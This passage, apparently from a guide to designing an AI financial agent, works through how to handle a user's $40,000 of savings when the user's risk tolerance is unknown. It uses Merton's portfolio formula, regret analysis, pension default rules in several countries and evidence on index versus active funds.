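Some employers add money to a worker's pension when the worker contributes, for example 50 cents for every dollar up to a limit. With that match, a $1,000 contribution becomes $1,500 at once, and the pension's investments would have to fall by a third before the user had less than they put in. Putting the same $1,000 toward the card saves $220 in interest in the first year and about $490 over two years with compounding. Leaving aside taxes and investment returns, a user who expects to clear the card within two years gains more by taking the match first.

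But the user usually can't withdraw the money freely before retirement, and some employers take back their contributions if a worker leaves early. Both conditions are worse for someone with an insecure job, so the match comes after card debt in the right-hand column of the table.

An agent usually can't claim an employer's match by moving the user's savings. In the United States, contributions normally come out of wages, so the user has to ask the employer's payroll office to change them. The user can then draw on savings to make up for the smaller pay cheque. The agent can't tell from bank accounts whether the employer offers a match that the user isn't taking, so it has to ask.

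### The cost of leaving everything in the current account

An agent could avoid all these decisions by leaving the $40,000 where it is. That rules out a bad investment or a mistaken transfer, but has a cost the agent can calculate in advance. The table assumes that the current account pays 0.07%, the national average for interest-bearing checking accounts according to NerdWallet, and that the card balance stays the same unless the agent pays it off.

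| What the agent does | Interest earned in a year | Card interest paid | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves everything alone | $28 | $1,320 | −$1,292 |
| Pays off the card and leaves the rest | $24 | $0 | +$24 |
| Pays off the card, keeps $5,000 in the current account and puts $29,000 into savings at 4% | $1,164 | $0 | +$1,164 |

None of these options involves market variance, but the first leaves the user $2,456 worse off than the last, before tax. The user can't count on the bank to raise the checking rate. Interest checking paid an average of 0.07% in every month from January to May 2026, according to ALFRED's *National Rate* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data archive. Moving the money to just any savings account may not help much either. NerdWallet lists one at Chase, a large national bank, that pays 0.01%, or $2.90 a year on $29,000.

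Inflation adds to the cost. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September 2026, according to CBS News' *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). No annual figure is available for October 2026 because a lapse in government funding stopped officials from collecting prices in October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows that prices rose a further 0.4% in October 2026.

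If prices rise by another 3.7% over the next year, the user will need $41,480 to buy what $40,000 buys today. The current account would hold $40,028, even before counting the card interest. At 4%, the $40,000 would grow to $41,600, which just keeps up with prices before tax. Savings rates and inflation both change, so even an insured account doesn't guarantee what the money will buy.

Until the user gives the agent permission to move the money, each month of delay costs about $205 in card interest and lost savings interest.

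## How much risk to take when the user's tolerance is unknown

The user in the $40,000 example has $23,500 left after paying off the card and setting aside three months' spending. Suppose the user lets the agent invest this money but never says how large a loss would be acceptable. The agent must still decide how to divide it between a savings account and equities (company shares, here bought through a broad fund).

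Economists have a standard formula for the best way to divide money between safe and risky investments when they know a person's risk tolerance. An agent that doesn't know the user's tolerance needs to use the same mathematics to work out how much worse off the user would be if it guessed wrong.

### The formula for the equity share

The formula relates four quantities:

- w is the fraction of the money in equities.
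- m is the yearly return that the agent expects from equities, minus the return on the savings account.
- s is the volatility of equities, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly returns.
- g is the user's relative risk aversion. A higher g means a more cautious user.

A person's g determines how much of their wealth they would risk losing for an even chance of doubling it. Someone with a g of 2 would accept a possible loss of up to 33%, someone with a g of 4 up to 19%, and someone with a g of 8 up to 9%.

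The *certainty equivalent* of a risky investment is the guaranteed return that a person would value as highly. If the savings account pays r, the certainty equivalent of a portfolio with a fraction w in equities is

r + m w − ½ g s² w²

The first two terms are the portfolio's expected return. The last term deducts half of g times the portfolio's variance, s² w², to account for risk. Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, derive this expression for people whose g does not depend on their wealth. They assume that equity prices move randomly with constant m and s, and that the investor keeps w constant. Real markets don't fit these assumptions exactly, but Whelan obtains a similar rule without assuming that returns follow a bell curve, and finds that it captures at least 95% of the attainable benefit.

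Moving a little more money into equities raises the expected return at the rate m and raises the deduction for risk at the rate g s² w. The best share is the one at which the two rates are equal:

w* = m / (g s²)

Robert Merton worked out this rule in 1969, and the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) recommends it as a rule of thumb. Because the formula squares volatility (s), the best share falls by three-quarters if s doubles.

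To find the cost of holding some other share, replace m with g s² w* in the certainty equivalent, then subtract the value at w from the value at w*. The result is

yearly loss = ½ g s² (w − w*)²

An error of 20 percentage points therefore causes four times the loss of an error of 10. The same error also causes a larger loss for a cautious user than for a bold one, because the loss is proportional to g.

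### Why too much risk is the more expensive mistake

Suppose m is 5%, s is 18%, and the agent thinks g is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8. The ideal equity shares are then about 77%, 39% and 19%. The table gives each user's yearly loss compared with their own ideal portfolio, in percentage points of certainty equivalent.

| Share in equities | Bold user (g = 2) | Middle user (g = 4) | Cautious user (g = 8) | Average loss |
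| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.93 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| 19% | 1.09 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 33% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 39% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 45% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 77% | 0 | 0.96 | 4.34 | 1.77 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 2.44 | 8.44 | 3.69 |

Giving the cautious user the bold user's portfolio costs about 4.3% a year, while the opposite mistake costs about 1.1%. In both cases the portfolio is 58 percentage points away from the user's ideal, but the cautious user's risk aversion, g, is four times as high, which makes the loss about four times as large.

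To maximize the average certainty equivalent, an agent should put the average g into the formula. The average of 2, 4 and 8 is about 4.67, which gives an equity share of 33%. Averaging the three ideal shares instead gives 45% and raises the average loss from 0.30 to 0.41 points, because it treats every percentage point of error as equally costly.

The best share is still well above zero. A portfolio with twice a user's ideal equity share has the same certainty equivalent as a savings account, so even the cautious user would rather have any equity share up to 39% than none. All three users prefer a 33% share to none, as would anyone with a g below 9.3.

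### What this means for the $23,500

At 33%, the agent would put about $7,800 into equities and leave $15,700 in savings. If equities then fell by 40%, the user would lose about $3,100, a little less than one month's spending. With the whole $23,500 in equities, the loss would be $9,400, or nearly three months' spending.

Holding the 33% share instead of leaving everything in savings raises the certainty equivalent by an average of 0.83 percentage points a year, or about $195. Repaying the card saved $1,320. Knowing the user's exact g would add about 0.30 points on average, or $70 a year, so the agent has little reason to question someone with $23,500 about their attitude to risk. For a user with $500,000, the same knowledge would be worth about $1,500 a year.

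The calculation leaves out the $10,500 of emergency savings. Strictly, the formula applies to all of a person's wealth, which would give 33% of $34,000, or about $11,200. Leaving out the emergency money is more cautious, and it makes sense if the user would hate to lose that money and worries less about the rest. Das, Markowitz and colleagues find in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts* that people can divide their money into pots with different attitudes to risk and lose very little efficiency overall.

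Once the agent has chosen an equity share, it should keep to it. Balter and Schweizer prove that, among investment plans fixed in advance, people prefer a constant equity share to one that varies around the same average, whatever their g. For example, an agent that reads the same vague instruction as 13% in some months and 53% in others would hold 33% on average. Unless these changes happened to predict the market, they would cost a user with the average g about 0.30 points a year, the same as the cost of not knowing g.

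### Comparing one user's loss with another's

Averaging certainty equivalents means weighing one person's losses against another's. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, which is a problem for economists in the utilitarian tradition, who would add up people's utilities. Multiplying one person's utility by a thousand changes none of their choices but would let that person dominate the total. Balter and Schweizer avoid this by converting everyone's utility into money before averaging. *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (2025) and *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (2025) use the same conversion for a single investor whose risk aversion is uncertain.

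Converting the losses to a common unit doesn't determine how much each person's loss should count. A developer who cares most about the users with the lowest certainty equivalents would choose less than 33%. Setting one default for a million accounts means trading some people's interests against others'. The comparison is less troubling for an agent with one client, because the three users in the table are then three guesses about the same person.

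A more serious worry is that the calculation assumes the user's caution is well founded. With 77% in equities, the cautious user would earn an average of 2.9 percentage points a year more than with 19%. The formula turns this gain into a 4.3% loss by deducting 7.2 points for the extra risk. If the user dislikes equities because of a misunderstanding, for example that a broad fund often goes to zero, part of that deduction is a mistake. The agent should then explain how funds work before it assumes that the user is cautious.

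### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The default share is proportional to m, which nobody can observe directly. The best share falls to 20% if m is 3% and rises to 46% if m is 7%. The stock fund in the first section had an average return only one point above the savings account's and a volatility of 20%, which would justify putting just 5% in equities.

Past returns probably make m look too high. *Why Not 100% Equities* (2024), an essay from the investment firm AQR, points out that equities became more expensive relative to company earnings, which raised past returns and may not happen again. A designer therefore needs a forward-looking estimate, and should record it so that others can challenge it. *Optimal investment in ambiguous financial markets with learning* (2023) analyses a case in which an investor who is still learning about the reward for risk can simply put its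 current expected value into the formula.

Estimates of g also vary widely. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' preference for certain results, it puts the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. With a g of 1, the user would borrow money to buy equities. The middle of the finance range, 4.5, gives an equity share of 34%.

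In *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences*, Calvet, Campbell and colleagues estimated risk aversion from the wealth and investments of Swedish households. They found much less variety, with a median of 7.50 and a standard deviation of only 0.97. The formula gives the median household about 21% in equities, and a household one standard deviation above or below the median 18% or 24%. If an agent's users resemble these households, 33% is too high and the uncertainty about g hardly matters. However, households that own few equities out of habit or ignorance would look cautious in these estimates, so true risk aversion could be lower.

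### Choosing without probabilities

A designer who is confident that g lies between 2 and 8, but doesn't know how likely each value is, can use the *minimax regret* rule. A user's regret is their loss compared with their own ideal portfolio, and the rule picks the equity share that minimizes the largest possible regret.

Balter and Schweizer prove that this rule uses the geometric mean of the two bounds. Here that is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so the agent would put 39%, or about $9,100, into equities. The bold user and the cautious user would then each lose 0.48 points a year, and any other share would make one of them lose more.

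The result is close to the 33% from averaging, but the two rules can give different answers. If g could be anywhere from 1 to 10, minimax regret would give 49%, while averaging with every value equally likely would give 28%. Minimax regret ignores how many users are at each end of the range, so the mere possibility of a very bold user can raise the share for everyone.

A stricter rule would maximise the lowest certainty equivalent among users. It always chooses the equity share that suits the most cautious user, which is 19% here, and that share would fall to almost nothing if the designer allowed for extremely cautious people. Balter and Schweizer find the rule unsatisfying because it does badly for everyone else.

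The agent can do better by offering a choice of two portfolios, one with 58% in equities and the other with 29%. If users pick the one that suits them, the largest regret falls from 0.48 to 0.12 points. A single question could therefore cut the largest regret by three-quarters.

That question should be about losses, since few people could state their g. *Expected shortfall* is the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. If the savings account pays 4% and returns follow a bell curve, the expected shortfall of the 33% portfolio is a loss of about 7%, or $1,600. For a portfolio entirely in equities, it is 28%, or $6,600. The designer could set a limit on this loss and choose the highest equity share that stays within the limit.

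A designer who picks a loss limit for a user whose tolerance is unknown is still guessing that user's g. Das and colleagues show that controlling the chance of missing a target is mathematically equivalent to trading off return against variance, so every such limit implies a value of g. Allowing a 1-in-20 chance of losing more than 10% in a year permits 57% in equities and implies a g of about 2.7. Allowing a 1-in-20 chance of losing anything at all permits only 16% and implies a g of about 9.5.

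Loss limits are more useful for risk capacity. The agent could start with the share from the formula and reduce it if a severe fall would cut into money for necessary spending. The test should include a fall of at least 40%, because a bell curve understates how often crashes happen.

### Future earnings and age

The formula does not include the user's age or how long the money stays invested. If each year's return is independent of the last, risk and reward grow at the same pace, and Elm Wealth (2016) concludes that the best share is the same for a month as for a decade. Under *life-cycle theory*, which studies how people should save and spend over a lifetime, the young should still usually hold more equities, mainly because of their future wages.

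Wages from a secure job resemble the payments from a safe bond. If H is the present value of those wages and W is the user's savings, the ideal share of savings to put in equities rises from w* to w* × (1 + H/W), up to 100% for someone who cannot borrow. If w* is 33%, an H of only $48,000, less than 14 months of the user's spending, is enough to raise the ideal share of the $23,500 in savings to 100%. For the cautious user with a g of 8, H must be $98,000. Most people with decades of work ahead of them will earn far more than that.

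The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* also conclude that most consumers should hold most of their financial wealth in the risky asset. Morningstar's *Are Target-Date Funds Any Good?* describes a life-cycle study that recommends roughly 89% in equities for people in their 30s, 80% at 50 and 60% at 65. Language models already give similar advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people following the advice of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, throughout their lives. The equity share it recommended averaged about 65% and declined after age 45.

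But wages are less safe than bonds. Employers often cut jobs in recessions, when equities also tend to fall, so a worker whose pay moves with the stock market should hold fewer equities. Workers also can't sell future wages to pay this month's rent. A $9,400 loss is small compared with a lifetime's earnings, but it will feel small only to a user who can spread it over many years. An agent that doesn't know the user's age or job security can't assume the user can do that. If it knows that the user is young, has a secure job and won't need the money for decades, 33% is probably too low.

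### The case for holding only equities

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty go further in *Beyond the Status Quo* (2024), arguing that retirement savers should hold only equities at any age. They collected monthly returns from 39 developed countries between 1890 and 2023 and simulated an American couple who save 10% of their income from age 25 to 65. They built each lifetime of returns by joining blocks of historical returns averaging ten years, which preserves long booms and slumps. They simulated a million lifetimes for each investment strategy.

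The best fixed portfolio held one-third domestic equities and two-thirds foreign equities. Couples with this portfolio had a 7.0% chance of running out of savings in retirement, compared with 19.7% for those with a typical target-date fund, which moves from equities into bonds as retirement approaches, and 38.9% for those with short-term government bills. A couple who held only bills would have had to save 56.2% of their income to be as well off as the all-equity couple who saved 10%.

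The result barely changed when Anarkulova and colleagues varied risk aversion from 0.5 to 10. If it applied to every user, the agent wouldn't need to know a user's risk aversion.

Their data also show why their answer differs so much from the formula's. In a simpler calculation for an investor with a risk aversion of 4, they found these ideal equity shares:

| How they measured risk | Domestic equities only | Domestic and foreign equities |
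| --- | --- | --- |
| Over one month | 41% | 76% |
| Over 30 years | 70% | 99% |

The first figure is close to the 39% that the formula gives the middle user. The share then rises because foreign equities spread the risk and because bonds become riskier relative to equities over long periods. Over 30 years, the yearly variance of foreign equities was 0.75 times its one-year level, while that of bonds was 2.30 times as high, largely because inflation can erode bonds for many years in a row. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how returns behave, and an investor with a 30-year horizon has good reason to prefer the long-run figures.

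Those figures rest on less evidence than the number of countries suggests. The years from 1890 to 2023 contain only four separate 30-year periods. The foreign returns also overlap heavily, since Danish and Canadian investors hold nearly the same world market when they invest abroad.

In an essay replying to an earlier version of the study, AQR objects that choosing a portfolio and choosing how much risk to take are separate decisions. An investor should first find the mix with the best return for its risk, which normally includes bonds, and then borrow to increase the risk or add cash to reduce it. Anarkulova and colleagues tested this by letting their couple borrow at 1.4 percentage points above the yield on government bills. The couple borrowed an amount equal to 55% of their wealth and still bought only equities. They put 15% of the portfolio in bonds only when borrowing cost almost as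 little as it does for large institutions.

That answers AQR's objection about borrowing, at least for ordinary savers. The separation is still useful for an agent, which can choose one good equity fund for everyone and adjust each user's risk with cash.

AQR also points out that investors own every existing share, so one person can buy more only if someone else sells. If millions of agents moved their users' savings into equities by default, they would push up prices and lower future returns. Anarkulova and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such effects.

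The biggest obstacle to an all-equity default is the size of the losses the user might have to endure. During their working years, the couples with the all-equity portfolio saw its value fall by an average of 55% after inflation at its worst point. The balanced and target-date portfolios did little better, with average falls of 54% and 52%. Still, a 55% fall would reduce the $23,500 by about $12,900. A user who never agreed to such a loss may well order the agent to sell at the bottom, and the all-equity strategy works only for people who stay invested.

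Early Retirement Now's blog post *100% Stocks for the Long Run?* (2024), which favours all-equity portfolios for young savers, argues that people who contribute regularly shouldn't worry much about market falls, because they keep buying at lower prices. That helps someone at the start of a career, who has most of their saving ahead of them. But the $23,500 is already saved, and the user may not plan to add to it.

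For savings with no stated purpose, 33% is a defensible starting point. If the user says the money is for retirement in 30 years, the agent should propose a much higher share and give the figures for both. On the assumptions above, going from 33% to 100% would add about $790 a year to the expected return and raise the loss in a 40% fall from $3,100 to $9,400.

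## How existing default investments treat people who do not choose

Many workers never say how they want their pension invested, and a trustee may have to invest for a child too young to have a view. Employers, governments and courts have set rules for such cases for decades, and most now favor investments riskier than a savings account. Unlike the agent in the $40,000 example, however, they usually know what the money is for.

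### How many people keep the default

A 401(k) is an American workplace pension that lets each worker choose the investments in their own account. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large company that changed how workers joined its plan in April 1998. Workers hired before then had to sign up. The company enrolled later hires automatically unless they objected, and put 3% of their pay into a money-market fund, which holds very short-term debt and behaves much like a savings account.

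By June 1999, 86% of the workers hired in the year after the change were participating, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, who had had a year longer to join. At the same length of service, 37% of the earlier group had been participating.

About 60% of the automatically enrolled participants had kept both the 3% contribution and the money-market fund. Only about 1% of participants hired the year before had that combination. The two groups joined the same company a year apart, so a change in employees' preferences is unlikely to explain the difference.

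Other companies had similar results. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) reports participation above 85% at several firms with automatic enrolment. Without it, participation was 26% to 43% after six months and 57% to 69% after three years.

Some people also take a default as advice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that at the company Madrian and Shea studied, workers who had joined under the old system moved their own savings towards the money-market fund once it became the default for new colleagues. Automatic enrolment got more people saving, but it also left many of them holding cash for a retirement decades away.

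### The American rule on default investments

In 2006 about a third of eligible American workers were not participating in their employer's retirement plan. According to the Department of Labor's fact sheet *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant-Directed Individual Account Plans* (2006), automatic enrolment would have brought most of them in, but employers feared liability if the default investment lost money. Congress responded with the Pension Protection Act of 2006, and the department set out the detailed rule in *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007).

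Under the rule, an employer is not liable for losses that result from putting a silent worker's money into a *qualified default investment alternative*. The employer must still choose the particular fund prudently and consider its fees. Workers must get a notice before the first investment and again every year, and they can move their money elsewhere. Three kinds of investment qualify for the long term:

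- A *target-date fund* holds equities and bonds in a mix that becomes more cautious as the worker approaches retirement.
- A balanced fund holds a mix that suits the plan's workforce as a whole. One comment on the draft rule put the typical equity share of such funds at 60% to 65%.
- A managed account is a service in which a professional divides the worker's savings among the plan's funds, mainly according to age.

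None of these defaults has to take account of the worker's own risk tolerance or other investments. The department recognised that age may be all an employer knows about its workers. Fund companies still have plenty of discretion over how to invest for people of a given age. The SEC later found that target-date funds for people retiring in 2010 lost an average of nearly 24% in 2008, and the worst lost about 41%. A designer who picks a target-date fund for an agent should therefore check its holdings as well as its date.

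Many commenters wanted the rule to include money-market funds and stable-value funds, which use insurance contracts to avoid visible losses. They argued that these funds suit workers who change jobs often or will soon retire, and that a worker who saw a loss might stop saving. The department rejected both kinds of fund as lasting defaults because it expected their low returns to leave workers with too little in retirement. It also feared that employers would choose cash to avoid lawsuits, since a worker is more likely to sue over a visible loss than over slow growth. Finally, it thought workers might read a cash default as the government's or the employer's endorsement of cash for retirement.

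An agent's developer has the same incentive as those employers. Users may complain about losing $3,000 in equities but never notice missing out on $3,000 of growth. The developer can therefore call a low-variance default prudent when its main benefit is fewer complaints.

The department did allow cash for the first 120 days after a worker's first contribution. Workers are most likely to opt out during this period, and cash lets the employer return their contributions in full. After the 120 days, the employer must move the money to a long-term default to keep its legal protection. An employer can still use a stable-value fund indefinitely if that is prudent, but without the rule's protection.

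The department also rejected defaults with no bonds or similar investments, which one commenter had suggested for young workers. It replied that an all-equity fund may suit someone who actively chooses it, but that a default should preserve some capital. This is a judgement about consent as well as returns, and a reasonable answer to the previous section's case for all-equity portfolios.

In its low estimate for 2034, the department predicted that the rule and automatic enrolment together would raise pension income for 1.6 million older people by $1.3 billion a year, or about $800 each, and lower it for 0.6 million by $0.3 billion, or $500 each. Most of the extra savings came from wider enrolment, so the forecast is only weak evidence of how much holding cash costs savers.

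Several changes are under way in late 2026, but none concerns the limit on cash:

- A proposed rule from March would protect employers who follow a set process when they choose a plan's funds, including funds with private equity or crypto. It covers default investments too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties*. The final version reached the White House for review on 5 November, and HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reported four days later that its text was still unpublished.
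- The Treasury's final rules on automatic enrolment generally require the plans they cover to start contributions at 3% of pay and raise them each year until they reach at least 10%. They apply to plan years that begin after 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Rules Expanding Automatic Enrollment* (2026).
- Another Labor Department proposal, from 23 November, would remove a provision that lets employers weigh workers' preferences when they build a fund menu, as Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, reports.

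### Britain's cautious start and Sweden's equity default

The National Employment Savings Trust (Nest), a pension scheme the British government set up for automatic enrolment, took the worry about early losses more seriously. Its default was a series of target-date funds that began with a cautious "foundation phase" of about five years for young savers, to keep them from giving up after a bad first year. Nest targeted a yearly volatility of about 7% in this phase, equivalent to holding 39% in equities if equities have a volatility of 18%. It then took more risk for several decades and reduced it again before retirement.

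Investing cautiously costs savers little while their pension pots are small. Suppose a worker saves $2,000 a year for 40 years and earns 5% a year, except for 3% in the first five years. The lower early return reduces the final pot by about $2,400, or 1%. Skipping the fifth year's contribution would reduce it by about $11,000. The cautious phase is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than about one saver in five from skipping that contribution.

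About one worker in ten opted out in the early years of British automatic pension enrolment, far fewer than the government had predicted. But most people who opt out do so within weeks, before they have seen any returns, so this figure doesn't measure how many would have quit after a loss.

The same caution costs more for someone with a lump sum. After five years at 3% instead of 5%, the user's $23,500 would have grown by about $2,750 less, while the young worker would be only about $430 behind.

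Sweden chose a much riskier default. Swedish workers can invest part of their public pension in funds of their choice, and a state agency called AP7 invests for those who don't choose. Cronqvist and Thaler (2004) report in *Design Choices in Privatized Social Security Systems* that the default originally held 82% in equities, most of them foreign, 10% in bonds, and the rest in hedge funds and private equity.

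Since 2010 the default has kept savers entirely in AP7's equity fund until age 55, then moved them gradually towards bonds. The equity fund uses leverage, so it holds more equities than its savers have paid for. AP7 first set the fund's exposure at about 150% of its value and later reduced it. At 150%, a 40% fall in share prices would cost savers about 60% of their money in the fund.

AP7's approach is less reckless than it sounds because AP7 knows that its savers have a much larger and safer pension elsewhere. The funded part receives 2.5% of pay, while 16% goes to the main public pension, whose payments follow wages rather than share prices. An agent that sees one brokerage account usually has no information about whether its user has such a pension.

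The default did better than the portfolios people chose for themselves. In its first three years, which included the collapse of technology shares, the default lost about 30%, while the average self-chosen portfolio lost about 40%. People who made their own choices held far more Swedish equities and paid higher fees. The default also did better than the average private fund over the following two decades, although leverage helped in a mostly rising market.

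Few of AP7's savers can be said to have agreed to the fund's risk. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu report in *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018) that hardly any left when it added leverage. Some may have approved, but many had probably not noticed. An agent that raises its default risk should not treat a user's silence as approval.

### The prudent investor rule

Trustees invest money for other people under a duty of care that courts can enforce. Many American states once limited them to lists of approved investments, mostly bonds, and courts tended to judge each holding separately. As a result, a trustee could be liable for a loss on one stock even if the whole portfolio did well, and could face no penalty for holding bonds that lost half their value to inflation.

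The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, replaced this approach. Courts now judge the risk of an investment by its place in the whole portfolio. The trustee has to consider inflation, taxes, the need for cash and the beneficiaries' other resources. The act forbids no type of investment. Courts judge a decision by what the trustee could have known when making it.

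Suppose that after the card payment, the agent in the $40,000 example puts $7,800 into equities and keeps the other $26,200 in cash. A 40% fall in equities would look alarming in the brokerage account but would reduce the user's total savings by only about 9%.

The act also requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances make that unwise. A trust might keep a family business, for example, because the family wants to run it. An agent's expectation that a single stock will do well would not be a good enough reason to avoid diversifying.

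These rules are themselves defaults. The person who sets up a trust can write different ones into the trust document, such as never selling the family's shares, and a trustee who reasonably relies on that document is protected. The mandate can do the same for an agent.

### When an active choice works better

Employers can also set no default and make each worker choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial company that did this, more or less by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k). The company then switched to a telephone system, and workers who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

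After three months, 69% of the workers hired under the deadline system had enrolled, compared with 41% of those hired under the telephone system. The telephone group took 30 months to reach 69%. The deadline did not seem to make people choose carelessly, since their contribution rates were similar to those the telephone group eventually chose.

The company changed other things at the same time, including the funds on offer and the form, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But most of the other changes made the plan more attractive, which would have helped the telephone group.

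Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when a forced choice beats a default. In the model, each worker has an ideal savings rate, and the loss from a default grows with the square of its distance from that ideal, as in the previous section's equity share calculation. Changing the rate takes effort, and people give too much weight to immediate effort.

A slightly bad default can do more damage than a terrible one, because people may keep putting off changing it. In a simplified example, suppose changing the default takes $100 worth of effort, and a worker counts any cost after today at half its value. If the default costs $60 a month, changing it today feels like a cost of $100, while waiting a month feels like $80, which is half of the $60 loss plus the $100 of effort. The worker waits, makes the same calculation each month, and has lost $720 after a year. If the default costs $150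 a month, waiting feels like $125, so the worker changes it at once and loses only the $100 of effort.

In the model, a forced choice is best when people tend to procrastinate and their ideal savings rates differ widely. A default is better when most people want roughly the same thing, or when they know less about the decision than the person who sets the default. For this last reason, Carroll and colleagues recommend asking workers how much to save but giving them a well-chosen default investment, and Sweden's experience supports this approach.

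### What an AI agent can borrow from pensions

Users will probably keep an agent's default for years, as workers do with theirs. The bold investor in the previous section would lose about $148 a year by leaving the $23,500 at 33% in equities, which is too little to prompt most people to change a setting. An annual notice, like the one in the American rule, could remind users what the default holds, how much it could lose and how to change it.

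The 120-day cash period is also worth copying, without the automatic move into equities at the end. An employer can make that move because a 401(k) is for retirement. The user's $23,500 might be for a house next spring, and four months without a reply does not make that less likely. If the agent still doesn't know what the money is for after 120 days, it should ask again and leave the money in savings.

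Under the American rule, an employer may also treat a worker who directs part of an account as having chosen to leave the rest where it is. This would be a poor model for agents, because a user who tells an agent to buy $500 of a fund has probably not decided anything about the other $39,500 in the account.

An agent can ask the user about things that an employer has to guess, and it can update the portfolio when the answers change. A good time to ask is when the user connects the agent to an account, because they are already filling in settings. The company with the 30-day deadline asked new employees at a similar time, and only 5% failed to return the form. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to reminders and to the legally required paperwork that came with the form.

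At that point, the agent could require answers to the questions only the user can settle, such as what the money is for. It could offer a default for the fund and the equity share, with a clear way to change both. If the user in the $40,000 example says the $23,500 is for retirement in 30 years, a target-date fund becomes a reasonable proposal.

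## What to hold: the evidence for low-cost index funds

By default, the agent in the $40,000 example has about $7,800 to put into equities. It could buy an *index fund*, which holds a whole market in proportion to each company's value. It could instead buy an active fund, whose managers try to pick the shares that will do best, or pick shares itself. If the user hasn't expressed a preference, the index fund is the best choice. It usually costs less than an active fund, it is less risky than a handful of shares, and the agent doesn't have to predict which companies will do well.

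### The arithmetic of active management

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) proves that active investors as a group must do worse than index investors. Suppose index investors own $40 billion of a $100 billion market and active investors own the other $60 billion. If the market rises by 10%, to $110 billion, the index investors have $44 billion. That leaves $66 billion for the active investors, so their money has also grown by 10%. But active investors pay more for research and trading, so after costs their average dollar earns less.

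The proof doesn't depend on how clever active managers are or on whether share prices are accurate. Some active investors can still beat the market, as long as others trail it by the same amount.

Small yearly costs add up. If the market returns 7% a year, $7,800 in a fund with no costs grows to about $30,200 in 20 years. In a fund that costs 1% a year, it grows to about $25,000, which is $5,200 or 17% less. Swedroe notes in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that broad index funds charge as little as a few hundredths of a percent a year, and that Fidelity offers one with no fee.

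Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that the market changes as companies list their shares, issue more and buy some back. An investor who bought the entire US market in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60% of it ten years later. Index funds therefore have to trade, and active investors can profit at their expense. For example, new shares are usually cheap when a company first sells them, so active investors can buy them then and resell them to index funds at a higher price.

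Pedersen puts this effect at about 0.18 percentage points a year for new listings and 0.06 points for later share issues. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, also lose an estimated 0.21 to 0.28 points a year because they have to buy stocks that join the index and sell those that leave. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the estimate is 0.38 to 0.77 points.

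If active managers gain 0.25 points a year in this way, a fund with 1% costs still trails the index by 0.75 points. Over 20 years, the shortfall on the $7,800 shrinks from $5,200 to about $4,000. So Sharpe's equality before costs is only approximate, but the advice to an ordinary saver doesn't change. Pedersen, a principal at AQR, also considers low-cost index funds extremely useful for individuals.

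### The record of active funds

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, compares active funds with its indexes in regular scorecards called SPIVA. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report in the latest American scorecard, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. That was better than the 79% in 2025, but conditions favoured active managers. Smaller companies rose much faster than large ones, so a manager could beat the index by holding a few of them.

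Half a year is too short to judge a fund. Only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed their index in the first half of 2026, but Swedroe reports that 94.4% did so over the 20 years to 2025. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, found only three years in the past 25 when most large-company funds beat the S&P 500.

The company that compiles the SPIVA scorecards earns licence fees from index funds, so it has an interest in the result. It also counts every fund that closed or merged as a failure, and gives small funds the same weight as large ones. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) describes a study by Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley that changed both choices and used real index funds as the benchmark. The study found that 43% of the money in American equity funds was in funds that outperformed over the five years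 to 2024, compared with 15% in SPIVA.

The association's council for active managers, which supported the study, also has an interest in the result. Weighting funds by size is still the better test of Sharpe's argument, which is about the average dollar, not the average fund. Even with this method, which is more favourable to active managers, most of the money in active funds did worse than index funds.

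Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026) compares active funds with real index funds. Only 21% of active funds survived and beat the index funds over the ten years to 2025. The share rose to about 25% for the ten years to mid-2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

| Active funds | Period | Share that failed to outperform | Source |
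| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US large-company funds | First half of 2026 | 67% | Ganti and colleagues |
| All US equity funds | 20 years to 2025 | 95% | Swedroe |
| All types, compared with real index funds | 10 years to mid-2026 | 75% | InvestmentNews |
| US equity funds, weighted by size | 5 years to 2024 | 57% | Investment Adviser Association |

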